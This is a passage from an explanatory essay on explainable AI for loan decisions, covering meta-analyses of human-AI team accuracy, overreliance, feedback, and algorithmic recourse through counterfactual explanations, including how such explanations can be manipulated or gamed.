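To beat the score's 85, he has to reject more wrong scores than right ones. This is hard because he has 21 chances to reject a right score and only 6 to catch a wrong one. Without the attributions, he accepts 4 wrong scores, which is overreliance, and rejects 4 right ones.

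### The pooled results

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments. Since experiments measure performance in different ways, researchers convert each result into an effect size. This is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If officers' accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect size of 0.5 would mean a difference of 5 points, and 0.1 would mean 1 point.

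Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Two other meta-analyses look specifically at explanations. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) covered only nine articles, and *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) covered 27.

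| Comparison | Meta-analysis | Effect size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | Vaccaro and colleagues | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two | Vaccaro and colleagues | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| People with AI and explanations, against people alone | Schemmer and colleagues | 0.59 | 0.39 to 0.79 |
| | Haag | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
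| People with AI and explanations, against people with AI | Schemmer and colleagues | 0.07 | −0.15 to 0.30 |
| | Haag | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

People clearly do better with an AI's help than alone, but on average the person and the AI together do worse than the better of the two would alone. Nearly all of the improvement comes from seeing the AI's answer, not its explanation. If officers' accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the explanation would add less than 1 point.

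Vaccaro and colleagues also compared experiments that used explanations with experiments that didn't, and found no significant difference. They suggest that researchers pay less attention to explanations and more to how people and AI divide the work. That suggestion goes further than their evidence, because experiments with and without explanations also differ in their tasks and participants. The division of work had no significant effect in their analysis either. Schemmer and colleagues and Haag have better evidence about explanations, because they compare groups within the same experiment.

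Haag found that explanations had a larger benefit in studies with a higher risk of bias. He rated this risk by looking for faults such as unclear random assignment or the removal of participants afterwards. The effect was 0.05 in studies with a low risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Only four of his 33 studies had a high risk, but without them the average falls to 0.07, and its interval (−0.01 to 0.15) includes zero. In the comparison with unaided people, the effect was instead larger in the low-risk studies (0.62) than in those with some concerns (0.37).

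An effect this small is almost impossible to detect in a single experiment. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect size of 0.09, researchers need:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.09² ≈ 1,900 people per group

When an individual experiment shows a clear benefit or a clear harm, the result is therefore due to either an unusual case or chance. The average could hide many unusual cases. Schemmer and colleagues estimate that the true effect in a new experiment would probably lie between −0.59 and 0.74, so an explanation could do serious harm or a lot of good. Haag included more studies and found less variation, most of which came from five results. The type of explanation didn't account for the variation. The effects were 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, and they don't differ significantly.

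The two meta-analyses also differ in what they count as an explanation. Many systems give a confidence score with their answers, which Schemmer and colleagues count as an explanation and Haag counts as part of the AI's ordinary advice. The difference matters because confidence scores are easy to produce, and a lender that already displays them needs to know what an explanation would add.

### Gains from following the model more often

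Even a real gain in accuracy doesn't show that an explanation improved anyone's judgement. Suppose an officer has no idea when the score is wrong and accepts it in a random share *s* of their disagreements. Then:

team accuracy = person's accuracy + s × (model's accuracy − person's accuracy)

The 27 disagreements show why. If the officer always accepted the score, he would correct 21 mistakes and make 6 new ones, raising his total from 70 correct loans to 85. If he accepts the score in a random 60% of the disagreements, he gets 79 loans right on average. If he accepts it in 80%, he gets 82. An explanation that only persuaded him to accept the score more often, in 80% of disagreements instead of 60%, would therefore raise his accuracy by 3 points without helping him recognise any mistakes.

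When the model is much better than the person, a reassuring explanation will raise accuracy as well as trust. This is a problem for Davis and colleagues, who recommend measures like accuracy over trust because a designer can raise trust with such an explanation.

An experiment by Lai and Tan suggests that this happens. People tried to tell fake hotel reviews from real ones, which they could hardly do by themselves. Guo and colleagues re-analysed the results and estimated how much each kind of explanation raised accuracy:

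| Explanation | Gain in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Words highlighted by LIME | 10 points | 7 to 13 |
| Two similar reviews | 8 points | 4 to 11 |
| Randomly highlighted words | 7 points | 3 to 10 |

Random highlights contain no information about the review or the model, yet they produced about two thirds of the gain from real ones, and the intervals overlap. The model was right 87.0% of the time and people alone 51.1%, so accepting the model's answer in another fifth of the disagreements, chosen at random, would raise accuracy by about 7 points. The highlights may also have made people read more closely, and the accuracy figures can't separate the two effects. If the experiment had compared LIME only with no explanation, all 10 points would have appeared to come from LIME.

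Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) report in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that most early experiments had a gap of this kind. In every study they collected where explanations had improved people's performance, the AI would have done better alone. The table shows four of these studies, including the meal and apartment experiments described earlier.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
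| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Guessing a person's income category | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Judging the fat content of meals | 46% | 75% | 74% |
| Estimating property prices (average error) | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 |

The leaf experiment by Yang and others, which isn't in their collection, is an exception, because people with an explanation beat the model. This may be because anyone can see whether two leaves look alike without knowing their species. If an explanation shows leaves of the predicted species, a novice can check the prediction against them. A novice loan officer who sees a past applicant with similar debts can't check in the same way whether the new applicant will repay.

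### When the person and the model are equally good

For their own experiments, Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as an average person, so that people could gain nothing by simply accepting its answers. The difference in accuracy in the formula above is then about zero, so accepting more answers at random has almost no effect on the total.

Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the Law School Admission Test. The relevant comparison is between people who saw the AI's answer and its confidence and people who also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted influential words. For the logic questions, it was a written argument, because highlighting can't show that two statements contradict each other. The researchers tested both expert and AI-generated explanations.

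People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone in every condition, which is a rare and encouraging result. But adding explanations was not significantly better than showing only the AI's confidence. Explanations often made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects nearly cancelled out, as we would expect if explanations mostly persuaded people to accept the AI's answer.

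The experiments were probably large enough to find a useful benefit. In Guo and colleagues' re-analysis, the four kinds of explanation changed accuracy by between 0 and 1 point on the book reviews, with narrow intervals, and by between −2 points and 0 on the beer reviews. Their framework suggests that the explanations didn't help because they contained almost no information about the right answer beyond what was already in people's own judgements. Most adults can tell whether somebody liked a beer, so they learn nothing new when the word "delicious" is highlighted.

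One of the designs tried to make people more sceptical by also highlighting the words that supported the opposite answer, so that someone reading a review that begins with praise and ends in disappointment would be less likely to stop at the praise. In a pilot experiment with 50 people per condition, overreliance increased less with this design, but overall accuracy was lower than when people saw highlights for only one answer. The researchers then tried an adaptive version, which showed the case for the other answer only when the AI was unsure. It moved people's agreement with the AI in the right direction but didn't significantly improve their final decisions.

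### Does the machine have to be better than the person?

Davis and colleagues write that an experiment in which people accept or reject a model's decisions can show a benefit only if people alone do worse than the machine alone. They recommend tasks such as identifying tree leaves over recognising everyday objects.

Vaccaro and colleagues' pooled results show the opposite. When people alone were better than the AI, the team did better than both, with an effect size of 0.46 (0.28 to 0.66). When the AI alone was better, the team did worse than the AI, with an effect size of −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37). Chance is unlikely to explain the gain. If unaided people in some experiments beat the AI only by luck, their teams were compared with an inflated score, which would make the gain look smaller.

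One study that illustrates the difference used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI on several tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to accept advice about it. The bird result fits this well. If people had accepted the AI's answers at random, their accuracy would have been between 73% and 81%. To reach 90%, they must have accepted many more right answers than wrong ones. In the hotel task, random acceptance would have given an accuracy between 55% and 73%, so people could have reached their 69% without recognising any of the AI's mistakes.

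Davis and colleagues' condition is therefore wrong as a general rule. Following it would also lead researchers to tasks where the machine is much more accurate than people. On those tasks, an explanation that merely persuades people to follow the machine raises accuracy most, so the test is easiest to misread. Where people are better than the machine, such persuasion makes them less accurate, so an improvement is much stronger evidence that an explanation helped them judge the advice.

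Their example of everyday objects is still a sound warning, because people recognise a chair or a dog almost every time, which leaves few mistakes for a model or an explanation to correct. The experiment needs a model that is often right where people are wrong, and this can happen whether the person or the model is more accurate overall. If we swapped the accuracies in the loan example, so that the officer was right on 85 loans and the score on 70, a perfect team could still get 91 right.

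Vaccaro and colleagues' result has limits too, because it comes from comparing different experiments, and tasks people do well may differ in other ways from tasks they do badly. It also concerns AI advice in general, so it doesn't show that explanations are more useful when people outperform the AI. To find that out, researchers would have to vary both the explanation and the AI's accuracy relative to people's in the same experiment.

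### Practice with known outcomes

People can't learn when to accept advice if they never find out whether it was right. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines all 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' collection. In the typical experiment, participants had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on the correct answers. Only 10 of the papers included any condition where people learned the outcome of each case. Another review found feedback in only 6 of 124 studies.

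Berger and colleagues then compared the teams' results with and without feedback. A positive effect size again means the team beat the better of its two members.

| Experiments | Effect size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Without feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| With explanations and feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| With explanations, without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

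Teams that had explanations but no feedback clearly did worse than the better of the person and the model alone. Teams that had both explanations and feedback tended to do better, but the interval includes zero. The difference between these two groups is large (0.60), but its interval runs from 0 to 0.94. There was no evidence that feedback mattered in experiments without explanations.

Explanations may help by giving people something to learn from. A loan officer who practises on old loans, seeing each one's score, attributions and outcome, might notice that the score is often wrong about recent graduates when a low income is the main reason for refusal. Without the attributions, he may learn that the score is wrong 15% of the time but not which 15%. He also needs the outcomes, because each refusal looks reasonable from the score and attributions alone, and he would never find out which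 ones were mistakes.

The data don't firmly support Berger and colleagues' conclusion that explanations increase a team's performance only when people can learn from feedback. The figure for explanations with feedback comes from 24 effect sizes in at most 10 papers, while the figure without feedback comes from 148. None of the 74 papers varied feedback experimentally, so the studies that provided it may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues checked the other recorded factors one at a time, using Vaccaro and colleagues' records, and the pattern remained, but they couldn't check unrecorded factors. They describe their results as "by no means definitive".

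On the other hand, most studies report only average performance over the whole session. People who learn from feedback improve during the session, so the average understates what they have learned by the end. In the three studies for which Berger and colleagues had case-by-case data, people came to agree more with an AI that was better than they were, but only when they had informative signals to learn from. Haag's meta-analysis doesn't settle the question either, because he left out experiments in which people saw explanations only as preparation for later cases.

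Feedback is much harder to provide at work than in an experiment. The lender waits years to learn whether a borrower repays, and by then the loan officer has forgotten the attributions. Practising on old loans avoids the wait, but the officer can learn the wrong lesson from them, for example if most date from the years when the factory was shut.

### Making advice cheaper to check

Officers may also accept wrong scores because checking them isn't worth the effort. Suppose checking a score against the applicant's documents takes 5 minutes and catches half of the wrong ones. If the score is wrong for about 15 loans in 100, an officer who checks all 100 spends 500 minutes to catch 7 or 8 mistakes, or about 67 minutes for each. An explanation that cut each check to 1 minute would reduce this to about 13 minutes. Accepting scores without checking them makes more sense as the model gets more accurate.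 If only 3 scores in 100 were wrong, the 5-minute checks would take more than five hours for each mistake caught.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, the 2022 study described earlier, supports this account, since overreliance fell more when the explanation made the mistake easier to spot. The account also helps explain why so many other experiments found no benefit. A loan officer who takes the time to read a list of attributions still doesn't know whether the borrower will repay.

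Fok and Weld generalize this, arguing that an explanation can improve decisions only if it lets people verify the AI's recommendation. If a language model answers a question about a loan agreement and points to the relevant clause, the officer can read the clause and check the answer. An attribution of −1.0 for debt doesn't let the officer check the recommendation. At most, the officer can verify that the applicant owes 30.

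Guo and colleagues disagree. A warning that the model is unreliable, as in the earlier example, can prompt people to rely on their own knowledge, even though it doesn't let them verify any single answer. Berger and colleagues cite a related experiment, in which Rieger and others (2025) found that explaining an AI's weaknesses improved people's performance with it in a task requiring continuous control.

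The objection seems logically right, because explanations can help in ways other than letting people verify an answer. Fok and Weld's requirement is still good practical advice, because a designer can easily test whether people can check an answer. It is much harder to know in advance whether a hint will lead them to use their own knowledge well.

Explanations that look easy to check may not work in practice. In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look…*, Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024) tested 18 people with expertise in machine learning, mostly graduate students. Each participant saw a photograph of a bird, a model's prediction of its species and five photographs of that species, with matching parts of the birds marked, and then accepted or rejected the prediction. The researchers chose the photographs so that the model was wrong on about half of them.

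| | Fixed explanation | Interactive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right predictions | 85.2% | 86.8% |
| Rejected wrong predictions | 60.1% | 59.4% |
| Correct overall | 72.7% | 73.6% |

The interactive version let people choose which parts of the photograph the model should use and see whether its answer changed. This made no significant difference, and people still accepted about 40% of the wrong predictions. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it doesn't show whether either version was better than none.

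People in the interactive group seem to have gone wrong by treating a prediction that stayed the same as more likely to be right. They accepted 90.8% of the right predictions that stayed the same, compared with 75.2% of those that changed. But they rejected only 52.6% of the wrong predictions that stayed the same, little better than chance. When a model is consistently wrong about a bird, testing it repeatedly makes people more confident in its mistake.

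### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another remedy changes the procedure instead of the explanation. The lender could hide the score until the officer has read the application and recorded his own decision. If the score then disagrees with his decision, he has to think about why. Researchers call these designs cognitive forcing functions, because they make people think before they can accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in 2021 that they can reduce overreliance. This fits Buçinca and colleagues' earlier meal experiments, in which people seemed to skip explanations when they could simply take the recommendation.

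Less overreliance doesn't always mean better decisions. The officer who sees only the score accepts 17 of the 21 right scores and rejects 2 of the 6 wrong ones, so he gets 64 + 17 + 2 = 83 loans right. Suppose committing to an answer first makes him more stubborn, and he now rejects 4 of the wrong scores but accepts only 14 of the right ones. His overreliance falls from 4 cases to 2, but he gets only 64 + 14 + 4 = 82 loans right. A lender that measured only overreliance would think the new procedure had improved his decisions.

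The procedure also makes experiments harder to interpret. The stricter measure of appropriate reliance described earlier also has people decide before they see the model's output, which is itself a cognitive forcing function. People in those experiments may therefore rely on the model less than they would at work, where most software shows the recommendation at once.

### Dividing the work

In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues studied, the AI gave its input and then a person made the final decision. The lender could instead use the score alone to decide the clear cases and send the officer only the applications near the threshold, or those of a kind for which the score is often wrong. The officer would then spend his time where he has the best chance of correcting a mistake, and he would have fewer chances to overrule a correct score.

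Vaccaro and colleagues recommend designs in which people and AI each do only the part of the task they do better, but only three of their experiments assigned them separate parts in advance. The average effect in those three was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could easily be zero or negative.

The officer could also estimate the chance of repayment without seeing the model's score, and a program could then weigh and combine the two estimates. Berger and colleagues say the gains from combining independent judgements are well documented. Nobody has to decide when to trust the model, so there is no risk of overreliance or persuasion. But the officer no longer makes the decision, which may be unacceptable where the law or the lender's rules require a person to be responsible for it.

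The evidence is thinner for tasks in which people create something, such as a letter, a picture or a piece of code, though people often use language models for these tasks. Only about 10% of Vaccaro and colleagues' effect sizes came from creation tasks. Their average effect was 0.19, which could be due to chance (−0.09 to 0.48), but it was significantly higher than the −0.27 for tasks where people chose between fixed options. The researchers suggest that creation tasks combine parts that need a person's knowledge with routine parts that AI can do as well or better. For example, a loan officer writing to a refused applicant might let a language model draft the standard paragraphs and add the facts of the case himself.

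In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro also points out that people can draft and revise text with a language model, whereas most earlier systems gave a single answer. This could make mistakes easier to catch, because people read the text as they edit it. But the experiments in the meta-analysis were all published by mid-2023, so they involved much weaker language models than today's. As models improve, people may have less to add to a draft and less reason to read it carefully.

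## What should a refused applicant change to get a different decision?

The refused applicant has a score of −1.3 and wants to know how to raise it to 0. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) defines recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering inputs she can act on.

### The nearest approval

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving people a counterfactual explanation of each decision. In their example, a lender refuses someone with an income of £30,000 and tells him that £45,000 would have been enough. A program finds such values by searching for the smallest change that produces the wanted output:

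x* = the x′ that minimises λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's real data, x′ is an altered version, f(x′) is the model's output for that version, and y′ is the wanted output, in this case a score of 0. The first term penalises outputs that differ from y′, and d penalises versions of x′ that are far from x. The program increases λ until the output is close enough to y′.

The result depends on how we measure distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest:

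d(x, x′) = sum over features of |change in the feature| ÷ MAD of the feature

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance between an applicant's value and the median. It makes a change of 10 count for less in a feature that varies widely. Suppose the MAD is 15 for income and 10 for debt. Each of these changes brings the applicant's score to exactly 0:

| Change | Distance |
|---|---|
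| Debt falls by 13 | 1.30 |
| Income rises by 10 and debt falls by 8 | 1.47 |
| Income rises by 26 | 1.73 |

For her, the search would return a debt reduction of 13. With this distance and an additive model, concentrating the change in one feature never produces a greater distance than dividing it among several. If we squared the changes before adding them, the nearest approval would be an income rise of about 9.4 and a debt reduction of about 8.3. Wachter and colleagues prefer the version without squares because explanations with only a few changes are easier to understand.

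But if incomes at this lender varied more, with a MAD of 30, the distance for income alone would fall to 0.87 and the advice would be to earn 26 more, even though nothing about the applicant had changed. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) objects to comparing features this way, because how much a feature varies among other people doesn't show how hard it is for this person to change it.

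An unrestricted search can also produce useless advice. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. With a badly chosen distance, the search returned earlier grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4 for students whose actual averages were 3.7 and 2.7. With their preferred distance, the result for two black students was that they would have an average predicted grade if their exam scores were higher and they were white. This is evidence that the network used race, which could help the students challenge the prediction, but it doesn't give them a change they can make.

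### Changes that a person can make

Ustun and colleagues restrict the search to actions that are open to the person:

minimise cost(a), subject to f(x + a) = approval and a ∈ A(x)

The action a is a list of changes to a person's data x, and A(x) is the set of actions available to that person. Age can't decrease, a person can gain a doctorate but not lose one, and the number of credit cards must be a whole number. The applicant can't undo her past late payment, so the program doesn't change that feature.

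An ordinary search may fail to find an action even when one exists. For models that add up weighted features, as the lender's does, Ustun and colleagues' program either finds the easiest action or proves that none exists. In their experiments, this took less than a tenth of a second per person.

The proof depends on how much change someone decides to allow. Suppose another applicant earns 20, owes 5 and has three late payments, which gives him a score of −1.4. Paying off all his debt would raise it only to −0.9, so he would also need to increase his income to 38. He has recourse in theory if the program allows incomes to double, but none if it limits the rise to a quarter.

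The lender could help him by counting only late payments from the past two years, so he could improve his score by paying on time from now on. Ustun and colleagues found a similar problem in data on 30,000 credit card customers. They trained several models, varying how strongly training discouraged the use of many features. This had little effect on test error, but under the stricter settings some people had no recourse because of a feature that recorded whether a person had ever defaulted. The researchers suggest replacing it with one for recent defaults. A lender choosing between equally accurate models could therefore also compare how many refused applicants would have recourse under each.

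### When one change causes another

The searches so far treat each feature as if it could change alone. Suppose the applicant finds better-paid work and uses part of the extra income to reduce her debt, paying off 0.8 for every 1 that her income rises. If her income rises by r, her score rises by:

0.05 × r + 0.10 × 0.8 × r = 0.13 × r

She needs 1.3 more points. Raising her income by 10 is enough, because it also lets her repay 8 of her debt. In the search that changed only income, she needed a rise of 26.

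Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, build such effects into the search. They describe how features depend on one another with a causal model, a set of equations such as "savings are 30% of salary plus something personal to this individual". Their program then works in three steps:

1. It uses the applicant's data to calculate the personal part of each equation.
2. It replaces the equation for the feature she acts on with its new value.
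3. It recalculates every feature that depends on that one, and runs the lending model on the result.

The program looks for the easiest action that leads to approval after the third step. In one example, a person has a salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000, and the lender requires salary plus five times the balance to reach $225,000. The usual search returns a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if the person saves 30% of any raise, a salary of $85,000 is enough, because the balance rises to $28,000.

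Karimi and colleagues also tested 50 people whom a model had classified as risky customers, using German credit data. Actions from the earlier methods took 39% more effort on average than theirs when the model was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree. This advantage holds only if the causal model is right, and the researchers estimated its equations from the same kind of data. They also didn't have any applicants try either set of actions.

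Side effects can also make an action fail. In an example from Barocas and colleagues, a lender considers income and length of employment. An applicant who takes a better-paid job raises his income but resets his length of employment to zero, so the lender may still refuse him. If he stays in his job and waits for a raise, he may need less extra income than the explanation specified, because his length of employment grows too.

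Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causal models, which they consider difficult to build and to explain to the public. They also point out that people can use counterfactuals to look for errors in their data, and an error in one entry needn't affect the others. That is a good reason to ignore causes when checking a file, but not when planning to change jobs.

Even a correct causal model can give wrong advice if the applicant's circumstances change. The first step above assumes that the personal part of each equation stays the same while she acts, but she might fall ill or have to pay more rent. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) similarly notes that when data show the same person's outcomes before and after acting, the unobserved influences at the two times may be related but needn't be identical.

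### Why equal attributions don't mean equal chances

Income and debt each contributed −1.0 to the applicant's score, so a letter listing the main reasons for her refusal would give them equal weight. But the attributions compare her with the average applicant, and reaching the average on either feature alone would still leave her score at −0.3. Barocas and colleagues report that official guidance on a US credit rule suggests a similar comparison with the average as one way to choose the reasons listed in such letters.

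Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, propose ranking features by how often changing them works:

responsiveness of a feature = feasible changes to it that lead to approval ÷ all feasible changes to it

Suppose the applicant can reduce her debt by any whole number from 1 to 30, and raise her income by any whole number from 1 to 20. Of the 30 debt reductions, the 18 that are 13 or more succeed. None of these income rises is enough by itself, but if she uses the extra income to repay debt as described above, 11 of the 20 succeed, which are the rises of 10 or more.

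| Feature | Attribution | Responsiveness, changed alone | Responsiveness, with repayments from extra income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −1.0 | 0% | 55% |
| Debt | −1.0 | 60% | 60% |
| Late payments | −0.8 | 0% | 0% |

A person's true responsiveness can be higher or lower than the score, because she may face limits that the lender doesn't know about. If the applicant's creditors accept only repayments of 15 or 30, for example, both of her options lead to approval, and the true score for debt is 100%. Cheon and colleagues call the score an upper bound on the true responsiveness, which is correct for a score of 0, since removing options can't create one that works.

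The researchers then tested how often LIME and SHAP identify a feature that would help. They trained models on three public loan datasets and listed up to four features for each refused applicant, the number that US guidance recommends for refusal letters. The table gives percentages of the applicants whom a logistic regression refused. "Useful" means that changing only that feature, along with any others that change automatically as a result, could lead to approval.

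| Data | No change works | Only changing several features works | Changing one feature can work | SHAP lists a useful feature | LIME lists a useful feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity loans | 22.2% | 36.8% | 41.0% | 22.7% | 7.3% |
| German credit | 7.4% | 18.3% | 74.2% | 0.0% | 8.3% |
| Give Me Credit | 15.6% | 12.0% | 72.4% | 53.2% | 34.5% |

For home equity loans, 77.3% of SHAP's lists contained no useful feature. That figure makes SHAP look somewhat worse than it is, because no method could have listed a useful feature for more than 41.0% of these people. Among people whom a single change could help, SHAP still missed the useful features nearly half the time on the home equity data and every time on the German data. Removing features that nobody can change, such as age, before making the lists helped only partly. On the home equity data, the share of lists with a useful feature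 rose from 22.7% to 29.7%.

Responsiveness scores show which feature to name, but the applicant also needs to know how far to change it and in which direction. In another of Cheon and colleagues' tests, one person was using 99% of his available credit. The model would approve him if he reduced this to 66% but not if he reduced it to 55%. For another applicant, who earned 4,100 a month, the only income change that would lead to approval was a drop of at least 581. A lender that can give exact amounts should do so, because "Reduce your debt by 13" is more useful to the applicant than a statement that 60% of possible reductions would work.

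### People with no way to be approved

The share of refused people with no recourse also depends on the type of model. On the home equity data, it was 22.2% for the logistic regression and 53.1% for XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. On the Give Me Credit data, it was 15.6% for the logistic regression and 0.2% for a random forest. The true shares are probably higher, because the researchers ruled out only changes that are impossible for everyone, and some people face other limits, such as being unable to earn more while caring for a relative.

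Cheon and colleagues suggest that a company could withhold explanations from people who can't change the decision, and notify developers or regulators instead. Notifying developers is sensible, because they may be able to replace a feature such as "ever defaulted". Withholding the explanation is harder to defend, since someone without recourse may still want to check whether the refusal was based on a mistake. The lender could give the reasons and say that acting on them won't change the decision. The applicant would then know to try another lender rather than spend a year working towards an approval that this one can't give.

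Sometimes someone other than the affected person can make the necessary change. In Amarasinghe and colleagues' example of an early-warning system for police departments, a model flags an officer whose superiors have regularly sent him to high-stress incidents. He can't choose his own assignments, but the department can give him different ones. A search limited to the officer's own actions would miss this solution.

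### If the model changes before she returns

Suppose the applicant takes a year to pay off 13 of her debt. Meanwhile, the lender retrains its model on newer loans, and the weight on debt changes from −0.10 to −0.12. With an income of 40, a debt of 17 and one late payment, she now scores −0.34, so the lender refuses her again even though she followed the advice exactly.

To reduce this risk, the lender could look for the smallest change that works under a range of plausible future models. If it expects the weight on debt to stay between −0.08 and −0.12 and the other numbers to stay the same, she needs to pay off about 16 instead of 13. The extra 3 will have been unnecessary if the model doesn't change. A wider range would protect her against more models but require her to pay off even more.

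The lender could also promise to judge the applicant by the old model if she returns within a year. The lender would then bear the risk that the old model has become inaccurate. This seems fairer, because the lender decides when to retrain and the applicant can't predict when that will happen.

Other applicants can also make the advice fail. If a lender has money for only 100 loans and gives them to the highest scorers, the score needed for approval depends on everyone else, so advice that works for one person may fail when 500 people follow it. *Your Recourse, My Loss?* (2025) examines how one person's success can affect others seeking recourse from the same provider. Most earlier work considered each person separately. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) is another recent attempt to produce advice that lasts.

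### Who chooses the advice?

The applicant can reach a score of 0 in many ways, and the lender decides which of them to show her. If she expects an inheritance, paying off 13 may be easy. If she has just finished a degree, she may find it easier to raise her income. Barocas and colleagues point out that a lender can't know this without collecting more information about her life, which invades her privacy. If it guesses, it is deciding what is best for her. It could also choose the advice that earns it the most money, such as moving her debts into one of its own products.

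Showing her several options would let her choose. The lender may resist, because enough counterfactuals would reveal its model. With this lender's formula, an applicant who learns from just two counterfactuals that 13 less debt and 26 more income have the same effect knows that the model gives debt twice the weight of income. Letting people state their own limits would also help with the choice. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) is part of a growing literature on personalising recourse.

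Some groups may also have to change much more than others to get a different decision from the same model. Ustun and colleagues measured the difficulty of an action by how many percentiles a person has to move on the feature that changes most. They trained one model on everyone and another without people under 35, who are often missing from credit data because they haven't borrowed before. The median young adult had to move 14 percentiles under the first model and 66 under the second. The difference was smaller in other age groups.

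An auditor might check for such differences by running a counterfactual search for men and women and comparing how much each group must change on average. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) shows that a dishonest lender can pass this test. Many search programs start from the applicant's data and improve the answer step by step, so they can stop at one solution and miss another that requires much less change. The researchers trained models for which a search from the real data recommended equally large changes to both groups. Shifting the starting point slightly led the search to recommend much smaller changes to one group. In one example, the lender adds half a year to men's ages before running the search.

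On loan and crime data, this trick made recourse 2 to 20 times easier for the favoured group. Adding random noise to the starting point, letting the search change fewer features, and using a simpler model all reduced the problem. The trick depends on a search that can get stuck, so it wouldn't work against Ustun and colleagues' program, which always finds the easiest action for a model like the lender's.

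### Raising the score without becoming a better borrower

The applicant could pay off 13 of her recorded debt by borrowing the money from her brother. Her score would rise to 0, although she would owe as much as before. If she instead paid off the 13 by spending less, she would be better able to repay a new loan. The model would give her the same score either way, because it counts only the debt recorded in her file.

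Barocas and colleagues treat such gaming as one case of a more general problem, which is that features don't correspond neatly to actions. A lender that advises an applicant to reduce her debt has a particular way in mind, but she may reduce it in another way.

Some advice would make a person a worse borrower. In their comparison of the two age groups, Ustun and colleagues treated every feature except age and number of dependents as changeable, then listed the smallest changes that would get a 28-year-old approved. For the model trained on everyone, the list included using slightly more of the available credit and being 60 to 89 days late with a payment once instead of never. The program solved the problem correctly, but the limits set for it allowed actions that no lender would want to recommend.

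Ustun and colleagues suggest a way to measure applicants' incentive to game a model. A developer calculates how hard recourse is twice, first allowing changes only to features that cause creditworthiness, such as income, and then also to features that people can easily manipulate, such as their social media presence. If recourse is much easier the second time, the incentive is strong. The developer can then remove the manipulable features, though this may make the model less accurate.

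Gaming also makes advice less likely to keep working. If many applicants hide debts by borrowing from relatives, more people with low recorded debt will default, and a retrained model will give debt less weight. Someone who really pays off 13 will then gain less from it. Advice that improves people's ability to repay is more likely to keep working after retraining, because the new loan records should show that it helps people repay. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) pairs these two qualities in its title.

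But some refused applicants would have repaid the loan. They don't need to become better borrowers, and it is unfair to make them do so because the model's prediction was wrong. For them, a change that only raises the score leads to the right decision. The lender can't identify these people in advance, so it has good reason to recommend only changes that make repayment more likely, as long as applicants also have a way to show that the prediction about them is wrong.

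### Does the advice get anyone a loan?

For recourse, Davis and colleagues propose giving people an input and a model's decision, then asking what would have to change to get a better decision. Some people also see an explanation. Davis and colleagues cite GlassBox, a system in which users play an assigned character and question a loan program about its decisions. They also note that existing tools for exploring such changes mainly serve developers and end users, leaving the people affected by decisions with little support.

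The proposed test is too easy for counterfactual explanations, because anyone who has just read "reduce your debt by 13" can repeat it. A better question would be how much debt the applicant must pay off if her income also rises by 10. The answer is 8, and people can work it out only if they have understood how income and debt combine. Even this question would measure only what people know, not whether they could find the money.

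The main technical papers don't show whether refused applicants who follow the advice later get a better decision either. Wachter and colleagues, Ustun and colleagues, Karimi and colleagues, Slack and colleagues, and Cheon and colleagues all tested their methods by calculation on existing or artificial data, which shows what a model would require of people. None of the five papers reports an experiment in which refused applicants received the advice, acted on it and applied again. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) reports that organisations that want to use counterfactual explanations say they are easy to understand, but an applicant can understand the advice and still be unable to follow it.

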